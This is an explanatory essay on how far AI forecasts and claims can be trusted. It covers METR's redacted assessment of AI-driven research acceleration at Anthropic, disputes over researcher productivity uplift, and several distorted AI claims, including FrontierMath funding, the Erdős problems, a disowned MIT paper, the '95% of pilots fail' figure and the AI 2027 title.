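Accuracy in predicting test scores is also weak evidence of who is right on larger questions. The tournament's organisers found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. We can't learn much about real sceptics from this survey,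 because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will match humans if they interpret the scores differently. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for much later dates than Eli Lifland.

A good record over one or two years is a reason to take a forecaster's next prediction of test scores seriously and to prefer their method to guesswork. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will transform society by 2030, because a forecaster can predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge how closely benchmarks resemble work.

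Forecasters who do well on one kind of question can do worse on economic ones. The AI Digest's forecasters came close on several benchmarks, but the AI companies' revenue was nearly twice what they expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* put its leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on economic questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

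Yet people who expected AI to have little effect so far on total output or employment were right. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected this, so it does little to show whether those who predict a transformation are right or those who don't. Both groups can say that companies are buying AI quickly and that the wider economy takes longer to change. Their predictions differ only for later years, and the larger the change someone expects by 2030, the sooner it should appear in national statistics.

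Researchers know little about how forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that the next task is to learn how this success declines on less ordinary ones. For people, the 2022 tournament will provide some evidence in 2030, when more of its questions come due. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, they will score 0.98 and 0.83 respectively. If not, both groups will score below 0.01, and the question will hardly help anyone decide which group to trust.

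## Evidence that only the companies can see

Anyone can check a forecast of a public test score, but checking whether AI is already speeding up the development of better AI is much harder, because nearly all the evidence is inside the companies, which use new models before they announce them. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of this evidence. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and within a week a prominent forecast of when AI will automate AI research had changed because of them.

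### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

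Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and redact any non-public information from the published text. METR did not ask to try unreleased models during the assessment and was not given the chance, so it worked from Anthropic's records of them.

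Those records included the date when most employees could first use each model, which matters because some models are never released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could explain their scores by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace, which a single jump doesn't explain.

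METR estimates that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions, such as how difficulty is spread across the tasks. When METR varied these assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

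The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is the less reliable estimate.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors mattering more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took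 a day or two to set up and now try far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted estimates of how fast its algorithms are improving, other intermediate measures of progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. This material included most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

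The reason is plausible. A proven way to do AI research faster would be valuable to a competitor, and people who worry about a race between companies should not want it to spread. But the same reason could be used to withhold a fact that was merely embarrassing to a company about to sell shares, and a reader of the published version can't tell the difference.

The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can see how the index rose and argue about which models and assumptions METR should have used, but they can't do this for the 80% figure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop progress from accelerating further.

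Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. METR is in a position to know, but it also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group might read the same documents and put AI's share at 40%. METR's reading still deserves some weight, because according to Mowshowitz its staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so hope or expectation doesn't seem to have made them judge the evidence too generously.

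METR disclosed two other pressures on its judgement. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Part of the private evidence has since become easier to check. METR (2026) revealed on 9 November that "Model 3 Early" in the assessment was a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR had tested that version separately in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anyone Anthropic allows to use Mythos 5.2 can now run public benchmarks on it and compare the results with the assessment. That would test one point on METR's graph, but not its explanation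 of why the graph is rising.

### Anthropic's reports about itself

Anthropic also publishes assessments of the risks from its models. METR has reviewed several of them, including what the February and August 2026 reports said about automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

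The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at zero.

Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

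METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on these employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey. If two people overrated the model because they misread the question, and two others underrated it for the same reason, the follow-ups would correct only the overestimates. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, since the table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

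METR's other major objection was that AI could make research dangerously fast without fully automating it. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. So a company can be right even when its argument is poor, but METR could establish this only because the model was public, and there is no such public experience with a model that a company uses only internally.

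METR's November review of Anthropic's August report compares what the company said publicly with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and news outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

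"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and readers of the public report could not tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's overall judgement that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's doubts about its own estimate may explain the cautious wording, but the public report could have included both the estimate and the doubts.

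The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

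### From one estimate to a new forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project released new forecasts based largely on it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right, AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple formula gives about the same figure:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total acceleration − 1)

With a total acceleration of 1.9 and an AI share of 80%, the result is 1.72. Other figures from METR's range or a smaller AI share would give very different results.

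| Total acceleration | If AI caused 50% of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 |

Outsiders can use published data to argue about whether the total is nearer 1.4 or 1.9, but Anthropic redacted the evidence needed to judge whether AI's share is nearer 50% or 80%.

The 1.7 figure surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Kokotajlo had also estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. Now all the forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They say METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

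A surprising measurement can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Someone who took the 4% literally would start with odds of 1 to 24. To reach even odds, they would have to consider METR's findings 24 times as likely if AI had sped up progress that much as if it hadn't. The published evidence is hardly that strong, since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 from all causes. The forecasters had good reason to trust their model less than the 4% implies, because they had changed its inputs several times that year. But anyone who is now confident in the 1.7 is also relying heavily on METR's judgement of documents they haven't seen themselves.

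The forecasters used several methods to turn the new information into dates.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Assume the recent pace of progress continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at Anthropic that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
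| Extend the uplift that workers report for themselves | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date depends most directly on the redacted evidence, because the forecasters selected runs by the speed-up due to AI. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November. The last two methods don't need METR's 80%, and they still give dates in late 2027 or 2028. So someone who ignored the redacted evidence would probably expect a superhuman AI researcher only some months later than these forecasters do, but would still be relying on graphs and surveys from the companies.

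### More computing power for experiments

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but he later became less comfortable with them. One of his objections is that METR was confident training compute hadn't caused the acceleration but didn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Researchers use experimental compute to try out ideas on smaller models before a big training run.

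Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate how much this could matter. If experimental compute grew to twice its usual level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI. If the two effects multiply, a total acceleration of 1.9 would leave a factor of 1.53 for AI and everything else, which is still large but noticeably smaller than the 1.7 in the new forecasts.

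He also thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more computers. In that case the two causes are hard to separate, since AI would be the reason for buying the extra computing power. The difference still matters for forecasts, because an acceleration that depends on experimental compute can't compound as easily. A company can give every researcher a better model on the day it is ready, but building more data centres takes money and time.

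### Twelve times as fast, or 1.3 times

The argument about causes also depends on how much faster AI makes individual researchers. Cotra calculates that AI must speed them up a great deal to double a company's overall progress. Better algorithms and more training compute both improve models. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra progress, so researchers must find them roughly two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

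pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute doesn't increase, finding better algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar number. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to say how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average in October was 12 times. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

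Tadepalli finds such numbers implausible because of what they imply. Under his assumptions, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Large teams are inefficient, so in this calculation making everyone seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 50 times as many people. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject the trade.

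OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that, under the same assumptions, this means AI makes a researcher only about 1.3 times as fast. That would speed up overall progress by just 10–12%.

The two surveys didn't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI asked people to compare its best current AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful for research. If GPT-5.2 made researchers twice as fast as they would be with no AI, the total uplift would be 2.6. OpenAI's researchers may also be using AI differently, or may be poor at guessing how many colleagues they could do without.

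Even so, both answers could describe the same person. Suppose AI makes a quarter of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. Work that used to take 40 hours then takes just under 31, which is an overall uplift of 1.3. The researcher could honestly answer "12 times" when thinking about the tasks they give to AI, or "1.3" when thinking about the whole week. Tadepalli gives a similar example. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours with AI and thinks it would have taken a full working week without it, but he doesn't do all his work five times as fast.

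AI also changes which work people do. Researchers now run some experiments they would once have skipped as not worth a day's effort. If AI reduces a 12-hour experiment to one hour, the researcher may count 11 hours saved, even though they would never have spent those hours. The experiment may still be useful, but it adds less to the company's progress than 12 hours of the work they would otherwise have done.

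### When people misjudge their own speed

METR has measured how wrong such impressions can be. In a 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Randomising matters because developers who choose for themselves may save AI for the tasks it does best. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it and still believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

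The developers in this trial used AI tools available between February and June 2025, so the results can't show how useful AI is to researchers now, but they are still useful as evidence about self-reports. The developers' expectation was too optimistic by a factor of about 1.6. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed by the same factor, their true uplift is nearly eight, not 12. The trial is a good reason to distrust the polls, but a correction of this size doesn't bring them close to the 1.3 that Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey. In its May review, METR also cited the trial as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's employees could judge how well Opus 4.6 might replace a researcher.

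METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. This is the main reason METR considers the trial's measured uplift, between 1.04 and 1.2, too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some developers now run several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably measure how long they spent on each task.

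Becker and colleagues think the new data are an unreliable guide to AI's current effect and are redesigning the experiment. The answers in Anthropic's polls, by contrast, are probably too high. That leaves a very wide gap between estimates of a quantity the forecasts depend on heavily. Developers who refuse to work without AI value it, but they may not be working faster, since people in 2025 also believed in a speed-up that wasn't there.

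### Ways to check private evidence

Giving outside auditors more freedom to publish would build on what METR already does. The terms of its reviews have changed over the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered companies a "silent exit", challenged redactions only when it had strong grounds, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Afterwards, it wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose. Anthropic could redact the review published in May or veto its publication, but did neither. For the November assessment, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on missing material.

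An auditor with these rights can establish whether a company's public statements match its private ones, as METR did with the factor of two. Outsiders still have to trust the auditor's interpretation. If auditors could publish everything, readers could check it themselves, but companies that let auditors in voluntarily would probably show them less. A second auditor could help without revealing secrets. If two groups read the same documents separately, and one put AI's share of the acceleration at 80% and the other at 40%, readers would learn how much the figure depends on who is judging. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both backed the idea of independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Chan and Huamani report that Altman supported giving them the same access as employees.

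A disclosure law, by contrast, could require every large developer to publish the same facts. Useful facts to require might include each model's test scores, the date when employees could first use it, and the amounts of computing power used for training and for experiments. With these, anyone could repeat METR's calculation of the acceleration and test Tadepalli's rival explanation. If only one company publishes such figures, it may help its competitors, but under a law it would get theirs in return. The law wouldn't have to make companies reveal how their algorithms work, though without that knowledge outsiders would still find it hard to tell how much of an improvement came from AI.

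A policy that Anthropic itself supports would also need such figures. In December Amodei published principles for AI safety legislation that include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. A government can't enforce that limit without measuring the speed, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores.

Legislators could also demand the documents. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A British attempt to get the documents without compulsion failed. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted version. White accepted that this makes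 METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

A subpoena could give a committee the redacted pages, along with internal forecasts and messages that METR may never have requested. The committee could then check whether the private expectations of Anthropic's executives match what they tell the public and investors. It would need expert advisers to judge the technical evidence, and if it kept the documents secret, the public would have to trust the committee instead of METR. The documents would also only cover the period before the subpoena, and the pace of research at these companies can change within months.

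METR or another group could also repeat the assessment at other companies. If AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, companies whose researchers use similarly capable AI in similar ways should be speeding up too. If they aren't, the cause may be something particular to Anthropic, such as its hiring or an unusually slow period before October 2025. Tadepalli already sees some evidence at Google DeepMind that help from AI isn't yet decisive, because its newest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks even though many people thought its internal models were weaker. This evidence is weak, as he partly concedes, because Google's internal models may still be behind and a company can catch up for many other reasons.

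The uplift would be easier to measure than any of this. A company could choose some of its research teams at random, give them last year's models for a month, and have outside experts compare their results with those of the other teams. An employer can assign tools to its staff, whereas METR's volunteers could refuse to work without AI. The company would lose some progress, and one month is too short to judge research that takes a year to produce results. But the company could publish the result as a single number with a margin of error, from which competitors would learn very little about how it does its research.

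## How claims change between source and reader

Outsiders can't check the evidence Anthropic redacted, but claims about AI also go wrong when anyone could have checked them. A result passes from a researcher to a colleague's post and then to a headline, and readers may never learn who paid for the work or what the researcher measured. Five well-known claims from 2024 and 2025 lost some of their supporting evidence in this way, or never had any. In each case, asking where the claim came from would have given a reader reason to doubt it.

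### A test that OpenAI had paid for

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI had built the benchmark from "new and unpublished" problems so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data, and most people assumed the test was independent of OpenAI.

The FrontierMath benchmark was less independent of OpenAI than it looked. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, owned them, and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose any of this. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only in time for the o3 announcement, when it named OpenAI as a partner without explaining who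 could see the solutions. OpenAI's access became public in January, after one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role, as Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had not prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work.

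The obvious worry was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised for the secrecy and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. But a company can keep that promise and still raise its score by testing many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best one. Epoch AI therefore began setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much lower score on those 50 than on the rest would suggest that a model had seen the other answers. With only 50 problems, a 25% score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal widespread memorisation but not a small advantage.

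In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. The gap may have causes other than OpenAI's access. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the set of problems changed between the two tests. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, points out that the original announcement contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The higher one might reflect enormous computing power, extra tools or a majority vote among many attempts. Undisclosed differences in test conditions could therefore account for the whole gap, even if the missing information about funding did more damage to people's trust.

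A score of 10% was still about five times what earlier models had achieved, and scores have since risen far above the 25% that people doubted. The benchmark also had errors unrelated to its funding. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the same page.

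### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI began posting about what GPT-5 had done with Bloom's list, and the claim grew as it spread. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the steps. The first post, about a single problem, acknowledged that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Next, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom's site did list the problems as open, but they had already been solved.

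Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). The phrase "found solutions", which The Decoder calls ambiguous, contributed to the confusion because it can mean either working out a proof or finding an existing one.

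GPT-5 had nevertheless found papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed, and he thought this "already useful and impressive enough". The mathematician Terence Tao likewise saw more immediate value in using AI to search the literature than in using it to attack the hardest problems.

Seven months later OpenAI made another announcement about an Erdős problem, and readers who remembered October had reason to be wary. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that a square grid gave essentially the most such pairs, and that their number therefore grew only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI reported that an internal model had disproved this. For larger and larger *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a small fixed positive number.

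This time outside mathematicians had checked the proof before the announcement. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, presents a shorter version that they had verified themselves. Bloom is the same man who had corrected Weil. OpenAI had asked for the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, but a reader with the right training can follow the argument without trusting anyone's motives.

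The mistake in October was a reason to trust OpenAI's posts less, but it gave little evidence about what AI could do. Suppose one person still gives an OpenAI claim of this kind a 90% chance of being right, while another, remembering October, gives it only 50%. Suppose also that nine experts are 100 times as likely to approve a correct proof as a faulty one. After they approve it, the first person should be 99.9% confident and the second 99%, so OpenAI's damaged reputation makes little difference once the proof has been checked.

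But checking a proof doesn't establish that it is new. Mossel (2026) argues that nobody can verify the novelty of a language model's findings while the training data can't be searched. That is a problem for obscure questions, where a model could repeat a forgotten proof. It matters less for the unit distance conjecture, because so many experts believed the conjecture that a published disproof would hardly have gone unnoticed. Alon and colleagues do trace the crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians, though.

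Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that tests for both correctness and novelty. It contains 68 Erdős problems, chosen by Bloom, that were open in August 2026. A model must write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026, which solved many of the 68 problems. The company could then support a much larger claim than the one Weil had posted a year earlier and deleted.

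### Data that nobody else had seen

In November 2024, an economics doctoral student at MIT posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool at an unnamed US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to a summary by The Decoder, teams that used the tool discovered 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Researchers who study AI and science soon discussed the paper widely.

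MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both named in the paper's acknowledgements, had reported their doubts to the university. They made their view public because the paper, though no journal had published it, was influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

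MIT cited student privacy law and did not reveal what its review had found. According to press reports relayed by Slashdot, the student said that the data were real but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. The glassmaker Corning had complained about the web address corningresearch.com, which the student had apparently registered. Because the paper didn't name the company, readers couldn't ask it whether the experiment had taken place. The prestige of MIT and two famous economists may have reassured people, but thanking someone in a footnote doesn't mean that they have vouched for the data.

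The paper's numbers can no longer be used, but its failure isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone had given a 30% chance to the claim that AI greatly speeds up industrial research, and thought the paper was four times more likely to appear if the claim was true than if it was false. The paper would have raised their estimate to 63%. After MIT's statement, they should return to 30% but no lower, because an experiment that may never have happened can't show that AI doesn't help.

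### Ninety-five per cent of what?

MIT's name also helped to spread a claim popular with sceptics. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that only about 5% of companies' AI pilots (trials before wider use) achieved rapid revenue growth, and the figure soon circulated as "95% of AI projects fail". Technology shares fell that week. Investors blamed the 95% figure and a remark by Sam Altman about a bubble in start-ups, according to Kahn (2025) in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

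The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which was based on interviews with people at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses collected at conferences. *The GenAI Divide* found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools made for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully implemented one. So 80% of the organisations had never run a pilot that could fail. As the podcaster Rob Wiblin pointed out in February 2026, a quarter of those that had run one succeeded. The success rate was far higher for general-purpose chatbots, which 50% of organisations had tried and 40% had successfully implemented.

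Challapally and colleagues confused these figures in their report by attaching the 5% to different things in different parts, and journalists added to the confusion when they retold the findings.

| Where the 5% appears | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, in a chart | Organisations that have successfully implemented a task-specific AI tool |
| Challapally and colleagues, in the summary | Pilots that are "extracting millions in value" |
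| Challapally and colleagues, in a list of myths | Enterprises that use AI tools in their workflows at scale |
| Fortune | Pilots that achieve rapid revenue growth |
| Kahn | Pilots that bring any discernible savings or profit |

A tool can save a company money without earning it millions, so these are different claims, and the interviews could support only the first.

Even that support is thin. Wiblin infers that the chart is based on the 52 interviews, in which case 5% means two or three organisations. If it was three, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's own figure of a quarter is no more certain, because only about ten organisations had run a pilot. If three of the ten succeeded, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

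The definition of success was also loose. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin calls this an extremely high bar, but it could equally be a low one, since nobody had to measure the effect. Challapally and colleagues warned that organisations might define success differently and that the figures were only "directionally accurate". Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objected within weeks that the chart gave no sample sizes.

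The researchers also had an interest in the result. They wrote for Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. They recommended agents that remember and learn, and named NANDA as one framework for building them. Kahn saw no sign that they had skewed the survey, but a reader who heard only "an MIT study" would not have known that the researchers were promoting a remedy.

Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures on a "learning gap", meaning that AI tools don't learn from feedback. Kahn's retelling shifted the blame from the tools to their users, describing the gap as people and organisations not understanding how to use them. Better AI could quickly fix a fault in the tools, but organisations might take years to change however good the AI becomes.

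The study does give some support to the more modest claim that in early 2025 few organisations had turned specialised AI tools into clear gains. Kahn mentions a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production. But Challapally and colleagues also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. People who cited the study as proof that AI was useless seldom mentioned this finding.

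### The likeliest year and the middle year

A claim can also mislead when every number in it is right. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI, in April of that year, and many people took the title to mean that the group expected it by 2027. In November they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at the time of publication, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought there was an even chance, were "somewhat longer".

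The two dates differ because forecasts of this kind are right-skewed. AI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, so the probabilities rise to an early peak and then trail off slowly. The following distribution is an invented example.

| When the AI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
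| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 77% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

In this forecast, no year is more likely than 2027, but the median is 2030, and the AI has only a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Shortening the forecast to "they say 2027" makes that outcome sound almost certain.

The difference affects how people should grade the forecast. If 2027 ends without such an AI, a forecaster with these probabilities gets a Brier score of 0.05 for the question, which is good, while the promise would score 1. The result would also be only weak evidence in favour of a sceptic who had given 2027 a 2% chance. The sceptic thought this outcome 98% likely and the forecaster thought it 77% likely, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

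Kokotajlo and colleagues corrected the misreading, but they had chosen the title. The format made the mistake more likely, since a story has to give each event one date. Each added step makes the whole story less likely, as with Williams's three predictions, but *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* adds that a chain of events can seem probable just because the story is coherent.

The forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They based this new forecast on new evidence, so it doesn't mean that people read the old one correctly.

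### Five reports, one source

According to Wiblin, Forbes, Axios, The Hill and dozens of others repeated the 95% figure. It came from the same 52 interviews and 153 survey responses each time, though to someone who kept seeing it, the evidence must have seemed to be growing.

A shared mistake shows how some of the copying happened. Fortune gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, but the correct figures were 52 and 153. Kahn, who also writes for Fortune, gave the same wrong figures, and so did Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues*, which cites Fortune's coverage. Virtualization Review (2025) had the correct figures a day after Fortune's article appeared, so at least one outlet had gone back to the study.

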